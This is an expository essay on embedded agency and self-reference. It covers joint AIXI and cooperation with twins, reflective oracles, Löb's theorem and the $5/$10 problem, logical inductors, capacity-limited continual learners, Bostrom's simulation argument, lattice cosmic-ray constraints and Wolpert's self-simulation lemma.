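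- If it cooperates, it expects 3*c* + 1.5(1 − *c*).
- If it defects, it expects *c* + 2.5(1 − *c*).

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *c* is above 1/3. This comparison uses evidential reasoning, as joint AIXI does. A causal decision theorist would object that the agent can't change the other player's move and earns 1 more by defecting, whatever that move is. An evidential theorist can reply that evidential reasoners who meet their copies get 3 each, while causal reasoners who meet theirs get 1. The causal theorist can accept those figures and still point out that each defector would have got 0 by cooperating alone.

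The joint model doesn't settle this dispute. Meulemans and colleagues say an agent could also use it causally, by updating its beliefs only on percepts when it compares plans. Such an agent could accept that its own behaviour is good evidence about its twin and still defect. They chose the evidential version because it allows new ways to cooperate, and because today's AI models already estimate conditional probabilities of this kind.

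Meulemans and colleagues' results on learning rest on two assumptions. The first, a "grain of truth", is that the agent's hypothesis class contains the true universe, including the agent itself. The second, a "grain of uncertainty", is that the agent gives every finite history some positive probability. Without this, the agent could be certain that it would never defect, and the probability of any outcome given that it defected would then be zero divided by zero. The second assumption is easy to meet by including in the class one universe in which everything is random. To meet the first, they extend reflective oracles to whole universes, and they offer an alternative called the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

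Under these assumptions, the agent's predictions converge on the truth, even if the other agents keep learning and changing. These agents also come close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent acts as well as possible according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Two agents with quite different programs might each be convinced that the other is its twin. If both cooperate in every round, each sees the other match its moves. A program that always cooperates would produce the same record, but an agent would do better by defecting against it. The agents could test their belief by defecting once, but neither has a reason to. Agents must meet additional conditions to reach the stronger *embedded equilibrium*, in which they respond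 to how similar they really are.

### More than one right answer

The contrary program leaves the oracle only one consistent answer, but a program that does what the oracle predicts leaves it several. Suppose *D* queries the oracle about whether *D* outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, *D* always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering no is also consistent, because *D* then always outputs 0, and so is answering by a fair coin toss. Someone who had the full text of *D* couldn't work out what *D* would do without knowing which oracle it was using. In a world with such an oracle, the law, the state and every program together don't determine even the probabilities of what happens next.

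The same thing happens with several agents. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and want only to avoid a crash. With one reflective oracle both keep left, with another both keep right, and with a third both choose at random and crash half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for each Nash equilibrium of such a game, some oracle makes the agents play it. So the oracle determines which equilibrium they play, which game theory often leaves open. If the drivers had different oracles, one might keep left and the other right, each confident that the other would do the same.

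Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. I find the second suggestion more convincing, because an agent that predicts only itself can use one oracle for everything. The first seems to need an explanation of how people came to share their expectations, and the theory doesn't provide one.

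Oracles can also differ in their answers about programs that never finish, since almost any answer about those is consistent. These answers could encode a table of uncomputable numbers. Wyeth and colleagues note that some reflective oracles are for this reason too complex for any program to approximate, even in the limit.

Wyeth and Hutter, who favour reflective AIXI, still regard its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation. They say it isn't clear how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself. It can already get an answer to any question about what a program will output, so a faster processor seems to offer it nothing. Real agents stop reasoning about one another when they run out of time, and Wyeth and colleagues present reflective oracles as one possible model of how that regress ends. But the oracle supplies the odds as if somebody had finished the calculation, while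 a real agent has to act on whatever it has worked out so far. (Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to calculations that are still unfinished, are an attempt to deal with this.)

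## A reasoner smaller than its world and unsure of its own proofs

A mind without a reflective oracle can have the full text of a program and still not know what the program will print. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. We might not know its output because it depends on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we might know that the computer calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, but not have done the calculation ourselves. Thinking alone could resolve the second kind of doubt, called **logical uncertainty**, but not the first.

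Ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from the rules of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

Demski and Garrabrant explain what goes wrong when a reasoner starts with rough probabilities for mathematical statements and updates them by Bayes' rule as it finds proofs. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that covers enough arithmetic, leaves some statements undecided, and no program can consistently settle them all. Nor can any program compute probabilities that respect all the consequences of such axioms. So none of the hypotheses the reasoner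 starts with is correct, and its probabilities can swing back and forth forever as proofs come in, like those of the learner who watched a fair coin and considered only two biased ones.

### What a reasoner can't prove about its own proofs

A more cautious reasoner might believe only what it can prove. Its axioms could be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also describe proofs, because a proof is a finite string of symbols that a number can encode. "PA is consistent" then becomes the statement that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

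*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* says that if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The same is true of any consistent theory that has a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. Adding "PA is consistent" as an axiom gives a new theory that can prove PA's consistency but not its own.

*Löb's theorem*, from 1955, is more general. If a theory can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*", it can prove *P* itself. With □ for "it is provable that",

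□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

The proof uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *L* is provable, then *P*." Suppose the theory can already prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*". It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose *L* is provable.
2. Then "*L* is provable" is provable too, since checking a proof is a mechanical task.
3. *L* and "*L* is provable" together give *P*, so *P* is provable.
4. If *P* is provable, then *P*. So *P*.
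5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if *L* is provable, then *P*. But this is *L*, so we have proved *L*.
6. *L* is therefore provable, and by step 5, *P*.

Gödel's second theorem follows if we take *P* to be "0 = 1". "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is the statement that the theory is consistent. A theory that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

A reasoner that trusts only proofs would have to prove "if I can prove *P*, then *P*" for every statement *P* to endorse its own soundness. By Löb's theorem, it can prove such a statement only when it can prove *P* itself. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The reasoner can prove "if I can prove the conjecture, then it is true" only if it can prove the conjecture.

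This is a practical problem for a reasoner that has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen. Suppose a machine is deciding whether to let a faster successor run a power station, and the successor will take an action only after proving that the action is safe. The first machine can't check all those proofs in advance, so it needs to infer "this action is safe" from "my successor has proved that this action is safe". If the successor uses the same axioms or stronger ones, Löb's theorem blocks that inference in general. Demski and Garrabrant call this the *Löbian obstacle*. The machine could choose a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would need weaker axioms than the last.

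### An agent that takes the smaller bill

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent with complete knowledge of its own program into a bad choice. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it gets whichever it takes. It has the full text of its own program and of its world. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

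Let *P* be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If *P* is provable and the agent searches for long enough, it will find a proof and take the $5. The first half of *P* is then true. So is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem *P* is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

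Everything the agent has proved is true. It knows the law and its own program, and it correctly predicts what it will do and what it will get. Its mistake is to treat a statement about an action it never takes as a guide to what that action would have earned. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a standard that a computable reasoner could meet, one that required neither certainty nor perfect probabilities. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day *n* means the reasoner gives the sentence a 75% probability that day. Anyone may buy or sell at that price.

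A slow *deductive process* publishes theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most *n* characters. Programs called *traders* read the price history and place orders. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

Most of the sentences are still unproved on any given day, so we work out what a trader's shares would be worth in every "world" that fits the theorems published so far. A world marks each sentence as true or false and obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all such worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A **logical inductor** is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

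Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 20, the trader has risked less than $10 and gains 50 cents every day from then on, so a logical inductor can't keep the price there. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "*A* or *B*" but can't prove either one alone. A trader who buys ten shares of *A* at 20 cents and ten of *B* at 30 cents has spent $5. Once "*A* or *B*" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

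Many good habits of reasoning follow from this condition. For example, prices can't swing forever between 40 and 60 cents, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high. A logical inductor therefore avoids the endless oscillation of a Bayesian who updates on proofs. In the limit, its prices also obey all the laws of probability.

The inductor also learns patterns long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, runs for a time that grows enormously with *n*, and always prints 0, 1 or 2, although PA has no general proof of this. For each *n*, running the program would prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2. These sentences are easy to write down, so if their prices stayed low, a trader could buy each one and profit when its proof arrived. From some point on, the inductor must therefore give the *n*th sentence a price close to $1 by day *n*, perhaps centuries before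 the run would finish. When no efficient program can find a pattern, the inductor learns the right frequency. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, its price for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm combines the efficient traders into a single "trading firm", which limits each trader's budget and gives less weight to traders later in the list. Every day, the algorithm calculates how the firm would trade at different prices and picks prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because a trader's orders have to change gradually as prices change, like the restaurant customers' responses to a published forecast.

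### A sentence about its own price

This rule about gradual orders also lets the market handle self-reference. Let *S* be the sentence "the price of *S* on day *n* is below 50 cents", with a separate *S* for each day. If the price is below 50 cents, *S* is true, and a buyer gains more than 50 cents per share. If the price is 50 cents or more, *S* is false, and a seller gains at least 50 cents per share. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling when the price reached 50 cents would make money at any price.

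No trader is allowed to switch so abruptly. A trader might instead buy a full share at 49 cents or less, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and trade proportionally less in between, doing nothing at 50 cents. If the price were always 49.5 cents, this trader would buy half a share a day and gain about 25 cents each time, so the price has to get closer to 50 cents than that. Another trader might do the same between 49.99 and 50.01 cents. As the market takes more traders into account, the price of *S* is forced towards 50 cents.

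On each day, the price is either below 50 cents or not, so *S* is either true or false. But according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the price moves around 50 cents so irregularly that no efficient method can predict which side it will be on. If we replace 50 cents with 80, the price approaches 80 cents, and the proportion of days on which the sentence is true keeps returning to about 80%.

A reflective oracle handles a contrary program by randomizing its answer. A logical inductor is deterministic, so anyone with enough computing time can calculate its price for *S* exactly and find out whether *S* is true. *S* is unpredictable only to traders with less computing time than that.

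The inductor does better with less awkward questions about itself. Suppose an efficient program writes down one sentence for each day. When the inductor's price for that day's sentence is clearly above 70 cents, it learns to give a price close to $1 to the claim that this price is above 70 cents. It remains unsure only when the price is very close to 70 cents, and that margin shrinks over time.

### Trusting later prices

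A logical inductor also learns to match its present prices to the prices it expects later. If it kept pricing sentences at 30 cents when it could be expected to price them at 60 cents a month later, a trader could buy now and sell then. Garrabrant and colleagues' *self-trust* theorem goes further. Very roughly,

E_now(*φ* | P_later(*φ*) > *p*) ≳ *p*

The inductor's present probability for a sentence *φ*, conditional on its later probability for *φ* being above *p*, is at least about *p*. For example, it might give a conjecture 10% today, but its present probability for the conjecture, conditional on later giving it more than 95%, is at least about 95%.

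Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it is about what a theory can prove, and the inductor only assigns probabilities. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as *n* grows. But the probability it assigns to "PA is consistent", which covers proofs of any length, settles strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute that statement (assuming PA is consistent). So the inductor can become confident that any particular search for a contradiction will fail, without becoming certain of the general statement, which Gödel showed PA can't prove.

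The self-trust theorem also has to allow for sentences like *S*, such as "my price for this sentence on day 1,000 will be below 50 cents". If we suppose that the price will be 50 cents or more, the sentence is false, so the right probability is zero and an exact version of self-trust would be wrong. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp test "is the later price above *p*?" with one that changes gradually from no to yes around *p*. If we suppose only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of about 50%.

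The machine with the power station needed to know that each thing its successor proved safe would be safe. Self-trust doesn't provide this, because it doesn't guarantee that any particular belief is true. It is closer to mathematicians' confidence in the work they will do next year, which doesn't depend on a proof of their own soundness either.

### Slow prices and no sensors

These guarantees all concern the long run, and none of them limits how bad the prices can be on day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can even name, for every sentence and every mark below $1, a deadline from which the sentence's price stays above the mark if the sentence is a theorem. Suppose a program could. To find out whether a sentence is provable, we could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a missed deadline, meaning a day on or after the deadline when the price is not above the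 mark. A theorem has a proof, and the price of any other sentence settles below $1, so it eventually misses a deadline. One of the searches would always succeed, which would give us a general method for deciding what PA can prove, and no such method can exist.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It wastes computing time and has no way to select which sentences to work on. A reasoner with an hour to make a decision would want to spend that hour on the few sentences that affect the decision.

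A commenter on MIRI's essay about embedded world-models objected more generally to ideals of this kind. The market does as well as any efficient trader, but it can be slower than all of them, much as AIXI isn't one of the programs it considers. Anything we can build is one of the strategies that the ideal compares. The commenter thought it misleading to call a good practical method an approximation to the ideal, like saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule "consult every chess player and weight their advice by their record". Another commenter replied that searching every possible line of play is also an impossible ideal, but chess programs do well by searching a few moves ahead. A cut-down ideal can therefore be useful, but the first commenter has a point that an ideal can be cut down in many ways, and we can't tell from the quality of the ideal which of them will work.

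A logical inductor also has no sensors and takes no actions, and its only input is a list of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues show that it can learn from data if somebody adds the data as new axioms that settle questions the old axioms left open. But somebody first has to turn a camera's signals into axioms, which is the problem that bridge hypotheses were meant to solve.

### An agent with a fixed number of cells

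Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, start with the body instead. In their field, continual learning, the "big world hypothesis" is that the world is always too big for an agent to learn completely, so the agent should keep adapting. Researchers usually build this into experiments by restricting the agent's memory or computing time. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted the restriction to follow from the fact that the agent is part of its world.

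Their worlds, such as the Game of Life, can run any program, and each cell's next condition depends only on nearby cells. An agent is a machine on a finite set of cells, with an internal state, inputs and outputs. If the cells that border its interior carry its inputs, the agent is equivalent to a dualist agent that exchanges observations and actions with a world it can't fully see. Here, Alexei's screen and controller are only a way of describing certain cells, which follow the same law as all the others.

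The agent's finite number of internal states limits what it can do. With ten cells of memory it has 1,024 states, so if its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. The further ahead it looks, the more of the world can affect it. In Life, a cell's state after one step depends on a 3 × 3 block of cells, and its state after 100 steps depends on a 201 × 201 block, or 40,401 cells. The agent also can't be arbitrarily small, and each of its steps may take several of the world's, so it misses some of the finer detail and some of what happens between its own steps.

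Time also limits self-knowledge. Popper's machine, for example, fell behind while simulating itself. Sung (2026), in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, considers a machine that has *T* steps to find out whether it will halt within *T* steps. If it has to simulate itself, it can certify only its first *T* − 1 steps, because it needs one step to report the result.

### Why the learning never ends

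Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure called **interactivity** for how well an agent keeps adapting. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, and *K*(*x* | *y*) the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y*. Then

interactivity = *K*(future behaviour) − *K*(future behaviour | past behaviour)

An agent's next 1,000 presses of a left or right button give a simple example, if we ignore its inputs. If it always presses left, both terms are tiny and it scores about 0. If it tosses a coin for each press, both terms are about 1,000 bits and it again scores about 0. An agent scores well only if its behaviour is complicated but predictable from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible score is limited by its capacity and grows with it.

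They also prove that an agent which maximises interactivity does worse if it stops learning. For the machine made of cells, though, they count any change of internal state as learning, which is broader than the usual meaning of the word. An agent that repeats the same patternless string of 1,000 presses scores about 1,000. It counts as learning only because it has to change state to keep its place in the string, as a music box does when it plays a tune.

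Their version for reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to increase a score, is more demanding. The agent contains a predictor of its own future observations and actions. Its score is the prediction error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. If the predictor stops learning, the copies are the same and the score is zero. If the agent's way of choosing actions stays fixed, the predictor may eventually learn everything about it, and further learning gains nothing. The agent must therefore keep finding behaviour that it can't predict yet but could learn to.

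Endless learning follows from this particular goal. An agent that only had to keep a lamp lit in a quiet corner of the board might learn everything it needed in a day.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the idea without an outside world. At each step, the agent saw only its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and chose the next action. A neural network chose the actions, and the predictor was linear. Networks with ReLU units, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero, soon failed to sustain their interactivity, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which leave out that component, did sustain it. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave that a fixed predictor could follow for a short while, but only one that kept learning could follow for long. Making these networks wider raised their interactivity slightly, and making them deeper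 raised it a lot.

The networks had at most four layers, but the training method looked ten steps ahead and worked back through all ten, so training the deepest networks was like training one with 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that this can make training unstable and may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. A different training method might therefore narrow the gap.

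## Physicists who ask whether their universe is computed

Physicists and philosophers have asked whether our own universe runs on a computer. They often argue about three claims at once: that we could be living in a simulation, that we probably are, and that we could find out. An argument for one may not support the others. For instance, if a simulation's interface exactly matched that of an unsimulated world, no experiment could reveal the simulation, even if we were probably living in one.

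### Counting simulated people

The best-known argument that we might well be in a simulation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published it in 2003. He assumed that a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a brain would be conscious, and that a technologically mature civilisation could afford to simulate the history of its ancestors many times over. Let *f*_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach maturity, *f*_I the fraction of those that want to run such simulations, and *N* the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people like us who live in simulations is

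*f*_sim = *f*_P *f*_I *N* / (*f*_P *f*_I *N* + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in 100 reaches maturity, one in ten of those is interested in running simulations, and each of these runs a million. That makes 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, so *f*_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. At a million simulations each, simulated people would be in the minority only if fewer than one civilisation in a million both reached maturity and took an interest.

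Bostrom's popular version, *The Simulation Argument*, concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no species at our level survives to technological maturity, almost no mature civilisation is interested in simulating minds like ours, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. The argument does not establish which.

Bostrom needs a principle of indifference to get from the fraction to the third alternative. Under this principle, if 99.9% of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information about which people those are, you should be 99.9% confident that you are one of them. Chalmers accepts a similar argument but allows that something might prevent the simulations, and he puts the chance that we live in one at more than a quarter.

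### Evidence that the conclusion puts in doubt

We estimate what a mature civilisation could compute from the physics we observe and the computers we build. If we live in a simulation, both are simulated, and whoever is running it may have very different physics and computers. The simulation argument therefore gives us a reason to distrust the evidence it relies on.

Bostrom replied in 2011 that if we are in a simulation, his third alternative is already true, and if we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument leads to the same three alternatives as before. But the second case can't add to the probability that we are in a simulation, because it includes only situations where we aren't in one. Chalmers replies similarly that if our evidence about computing power is badly misleading, a simulation is the most likely explanation. That claim needs its own argument, since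 we might, for example, just have overestimated what future computers will be able to do.

A version of the same problem arises with replicas of a Roman coin. Suppose a museum makes 1,000 of them, mixes in the original and hands you one coin at random. You should be nearly certain that you have a replica. But suppose that, according to the museum's catalogue, the original has a nick under the emperor's ear that none of the replicas reproduce, and your coin has the nick. If you trust the catalogue, you should conclude that you have the original, no matter how many replicas there are.

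Our ordinary picture of the world is like the catalogue with the nick. It places the simulations in our future, when the people who run them will have lost nearly all the small facts about us, so none of their simulated people will have exactly what you have in your kitchen cupboard. If the whole picture is right, you aren't one of those simulated people. To conclude that you are in a simulation, you have to keep the part of the picture that gives the number of simulations and reject the part that implies your cupboard isn't in any of them. The philosopher Jonathan Birch discussed this kind of selective scepticism in 2013.

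Still, it would be odd if the whole question depended on how much future historians knew about your cupboard. A better version of the argument starts before you have any evidence. Imagine a world with one original history and nine simulated ones, all realistic enough that nobody inside can tell which kind they are in. Your cupboard is in one of these ten histories. Before you looked, each was equally likely to contain it, and what you see now fits all ten equally well. So if you give a 5% probability to being in the original history of such a world, you should give 45% to being in one of its simulations.

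This version requires a judgement about which possible worlds are alike enough to get similar probabilities, but it doesn't require the simulators to know anything about your cupboard, and it doesn't assume that our picture of the future is right. It only limits which beliefs you can combine. You can't be confident both that the world contains many simulations like ours and that you aren't in one, but you could respond by deciding that worlds with many such simulations are unlikely.

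The chance that you are in a simulation depends heavily on how you adjust your probabilities in response to the argument. Suppose that, before hearing it, you gave a 1% chance to our descendants running 1,000 simulations of this kind, and a 99% chance to nobody ever running any. You could give these two possibilities weights of 1 and 99, then add 1 for each simulated history you might be in. The chance that you are in a simulation is then 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. Teruji Thomas defended an argument of this sort in 2021, and with enough simulations it leads to practical certainty that you are in one. Or you could keep the 1% as your probability for worlds with simulations, and divide it equally among the 1,001 histories, one original and 1,000 simulated. The chance is then just under 1%.

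If every simulated history adds weight to the idea that we are simulated, no discovery could ever count against it. Suppose scientists found overwhelming evidence that simulations of people are impossible. Somebody could still imagine a vast civilisation that simulates a trillion trillion planets, on each of which scientists find exactly this evidence. Counting every simulated planet in that story's favour would make it more probable than the ordinary one. Keeping the 1% fixed avoids this and seems more sensible. The answer then depends mostly on how likely you thought simulations were to begin with. Bostrom's argument makes it hard to dismiss the idea that we are in a simulation, but it doesn't establish that we probably are.

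### A grid and the highest-energy cosmic rays

An experiment might settle the matter if counting can't. Physicists already simulate tiny regions of the universe. They replace space and time with a grid of points to calculate how the strong nuclear force holds a proton together. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage asked what we would notice if our universe were a much larger simulation of this kind, on a cubic grid.

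On a cubic grid with spacing *b*, a wave traveling along a grid line can't have a wavelength shorter than 2*b*, because there are no points in between to carry the extra oscillations. In quantum mechanics, a shorter wavelength means more momentum, so the grid imposes a maximum momentum. This maximum is √3 times as high along a cube's long diagonal as along its edge.

Energy also starts to depend on direction before a particle reaches this limit. For the simplest kind of massless wave on a cubic grid, in units where the speed of light is 1 and momentum is the number of radians of wave per unit of length, the energy is

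*E* = (2/*b*) × √(sin²(*p*_x *b*/2) + sin²(*p*_y *b*/2) + sin²(*p*_z *b*/2))

For small momenta, this is very close to *E* = *p*, as relativity requires. When the momentum reaches 1/*b*, the energy is about 4.1% too low along an edge and 1.4% too low along a diagonal. Physicists inside the simulation could therefore discover the grid's orientation by comparing energies in different directions, much as Svozil's creatures could discover who was at rest on their grid by comparing clocks.

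The effect is largest at high energies, so Beane and colleagues turned to cosmic rays, particles that reach us from space. The most energetic ones carry around 10^11 GeV, more than ten million times the energy of a proton in the largest accelerator. Such particles couldn't exist if the grid were too coarse, so the team derived that 1/*b* must be at least about 10^11 GeV. The grid points can therefore be at most about 2 × 10^−27 metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. At that spacing, the error in the formula above would be less than one part in 10^15 at the accelerator's energies.

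Cosmic rays become much rarer near 10^11 GeV. Collisions with radiation left over from the Big Bang can explain this, but a grid with a spacing near the bound could also produce a cut-off. The sign of a grid would be a pattern in the directions of the highest-energy rays, aligned with the axes of the grid's cubes.

*Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) summarises criticisms by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. She says that searches for signs of step-by-step natural laws have found nothing, and that attempts to reproduce those laws with an algorithm usually conflict with the symmetries of relativity.

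Not finding the pattern is evidence against only one way of simulating a universe. Beane and colleagues assumed a fairly early simulation, with a cubic grid and a simple method of placing particles on it. Today's physicists have methods that reduce the errors a grid causes, and simulators could also use a finer grid or a program that doesn't divide space into points at all. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that our universe is simulated, that one in ten simulated universes would show the pattern by now, and that no unsimulated universe would. Not finding the pattern then lowers that 20% to about 18%. Finding it would be much more informative, but it would be direct evidence only that space is a grid, which might be true even if the universe isn't simulated.

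Hossenfelder also objects to the idea that Bostrom's simulators could save computing power by leaving out details until somebody looks at them. She asks what algorithm could recognise conscious beings, work out what they are about to examine, and fill in the details without an observable inconsistency. Climate models show how hard this is, because they can't calculate anything much smaller than about ten kilometres, yet small-scale weather affects large-scale weather. Modellers have to approximate the small-scale weather, and they can correct their approximations because they have real weather to compare them with.

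This is a good reason to think that a convincing simulation would take a lot of computing power, which could lower Bostrom's fraction. If each interested civilisation in the earlier example could run only 100 simulations, *f*_sim would drop from 99.9% to about 9%. But the objection doesn't show that a simulation is impossible, because simulators with enough computing power could leave nothing out.

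### A universe that simulates itself

Whether anyone could simulate our universe, at any cost, is partly a question for computer science. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, treats it as one. He uses two assumptions, and doesn't claim that our universe satisfies either:

- The **physical Church-Turing thesis**, in his version, says that an ordinary computer program could calculate any later state of the universe from its present state.
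- The **reverse thesis** says that the universe can contain a general-purpose computer, one that can run any program.

In practice, the second condition requires memory that somebody can keep extending. The Game of Life on an endless board satisfies both conditions, because a program can apply Life's rule as many times as we like and Life's patterns can act as a general-purpose computer.

If our universe satisfies the first thesis and some other universe satisfies the second, the other universe can simulate ours. This follows almost immediately, because a general-purpose computer can run any program, including the one that calculates our future. This is the clearest form of the claim that we could be in a simulation, though it leaves open whether anyone would run one.

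Wolpert then asks whether the two universes could be the same one. Self-simulation seems to rule this out. A computer that simulates its whole universe has to simulate itself, including the simulation it is running, the simulation inside that, and so on, which seems to require it to be more powerful than itself.

Kleene's recursion theorem deals with the objection in the same way as it let a program obtain its own text. Divide the universe into a computer and everything else. Let *g*(*t*, *w*, ⟨*R*⟩) be the complete state of the universe after *t* steps, if the computer starts with program *R* and everything else starts in state *w*. By the first thesis, *g* is something a program can calculate, so by Kleene's theorem there is, for each *t*, a program *R* such that, for every *w*,

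*R*(*w*) = *g*(*t*, *w*, ⟨*R*⟩)

Given the state of everything outside the computer, the program *R* calculates the state of the whole universe at step *t*, including the computer running *R*. This is Wolpert's *self-simulation lemma*. He also points out that another program can construct *R* in finite time.

The computer can't finish describing the universe at step *t* until after that step. Suppose it has 1,000 bits in its memory at step *t*, and the rest of the universe takes 50 bits to describe. A description of both takes about 1,050 bits, so the memory can't contain it at that moment. The computer can write it down only later, when it is using more memory. Wolpert proves that this delay is unavoidable whenever the world outside the computer has more than one possible state. The lemma therefore can't be used to tell Ann which drink she is about to order. It is also consistent with Wolpert's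 demon theorems, because *R* describes an earlier moment and never has to predict its own final answer.

The lemma guarantees that the program *R* exists, but a mind inside the universe would have trouble using it, even with the program in hand. The mind would have to supply *w*, the exact state of everything outside the computer, including its own body, and it has no way to collect all of that.

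### Which copy are you?

If a person runs a program like *R*, the simulation contains a person who does exactly what she does, in front of a simulated computer. Wolpert says that she could not find out by any experiment which of the two she is, and that all the copies are equally her, so it is meaningless to ask which is the real one. He contrasts this with a self-copying machine, whose copy acts independently once released. The simulated person goes through the same events as the person running the simulation, a little later by the outside clock.

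He also describes an endless series of copies, each inside a computer that belongs to the one before, but the lemma doesn't require this. In one of Wolpert's examples, which he treats as a mild form of cheating, a program reads in *w*, counts until step *t*, and only then does its calculations. At step *t*, the computer's state is just the data and a counter, which is easy to write down. The simulation includes a copy of the user, but that copy's computer has only been counting, so it contains no third user.

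A program that did simulate itself step by step would still have only a few levels at any moment. If each level ran ten times slower than the one outside it, then when the outermost level had completed 1,000 steps, the levels inside it would have completed 100, 10 and 1, and the next level would not have completed any.

The question of which copy you are is also not obviously meaningless. *R* stops once it has calculated the state at step *t*, so the program contains nothing later for the inner person, while the outer person goes on living. No experiment up to step *t* can distinguish them, but someone who wondered whether there would be a tomorrow would have a reason to care which of them she was. Müller's dying patient was asking the same kind of question.

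Wolpert thinks self-simulation may make it impossible to assign a probability to our being in a simulation, because it isn't clear how many times to count a person who is both simulator and simulated. Self-simulation does complicate the counting, but it would substantially change Bostrom's fraction only if such cases were common.

He also objects that many discussions assume all possible universes are equally likely. There are infinitely many computable universes, so equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity, when they must add up to 1. He is right, but Bostrom's fraction compares people within one world, so it doesn't need equal probabilities for universes. Someone who does need probabilities for whole universes can give more weight to shorter programs, as Solomonoff did.

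The self-simulation lemma shows that, for computers with unlimited memory and time, a simulation need not be weaker than the universe that runs it, so a chain of simulations within simulations need not end. Some critics of the simulation hypothesis have argued the opposite. Neukart and colleagues consider physical computers, which are smaller than the universe they simulate and obey the same laws. They argue that these computers would eventually run out of resources, halting every simulation further down the chain unless somebody outside intervened. Both conclusions can be right, because *R* may need far more memory and time than any real universe has.

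### What no general method can decide

Rice's theorem limits what a general procedure can determine about programs from their text. Wolpert applies the theorem to computable universes, because their laws are programs. No general procedure can determine, for every such law, whether its universe can contain a general-purpose computer or simulate itself. Nor can any procedure always determine whether one given universe could simulate another.

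There may also be universes that can simulate themselves accurately only up to a certain time. At that point, Wolpert says, the simulating people and the simulated people would separate into two versions with the same past. No general procedure can identify these universes either, and he concludes that we can never be sure we don't live in one.

That conclusion seems too strong. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every universe, but we would need to settle the question for only one. Similarly, no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print a 7, but we can see that the program "print 0, then stop" won't. If we can prove that a universe satisfies the assumptions of the self-simulation lemma, the lemma settles the question for that universe. We might not find such a proof for our own universe, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule one out.

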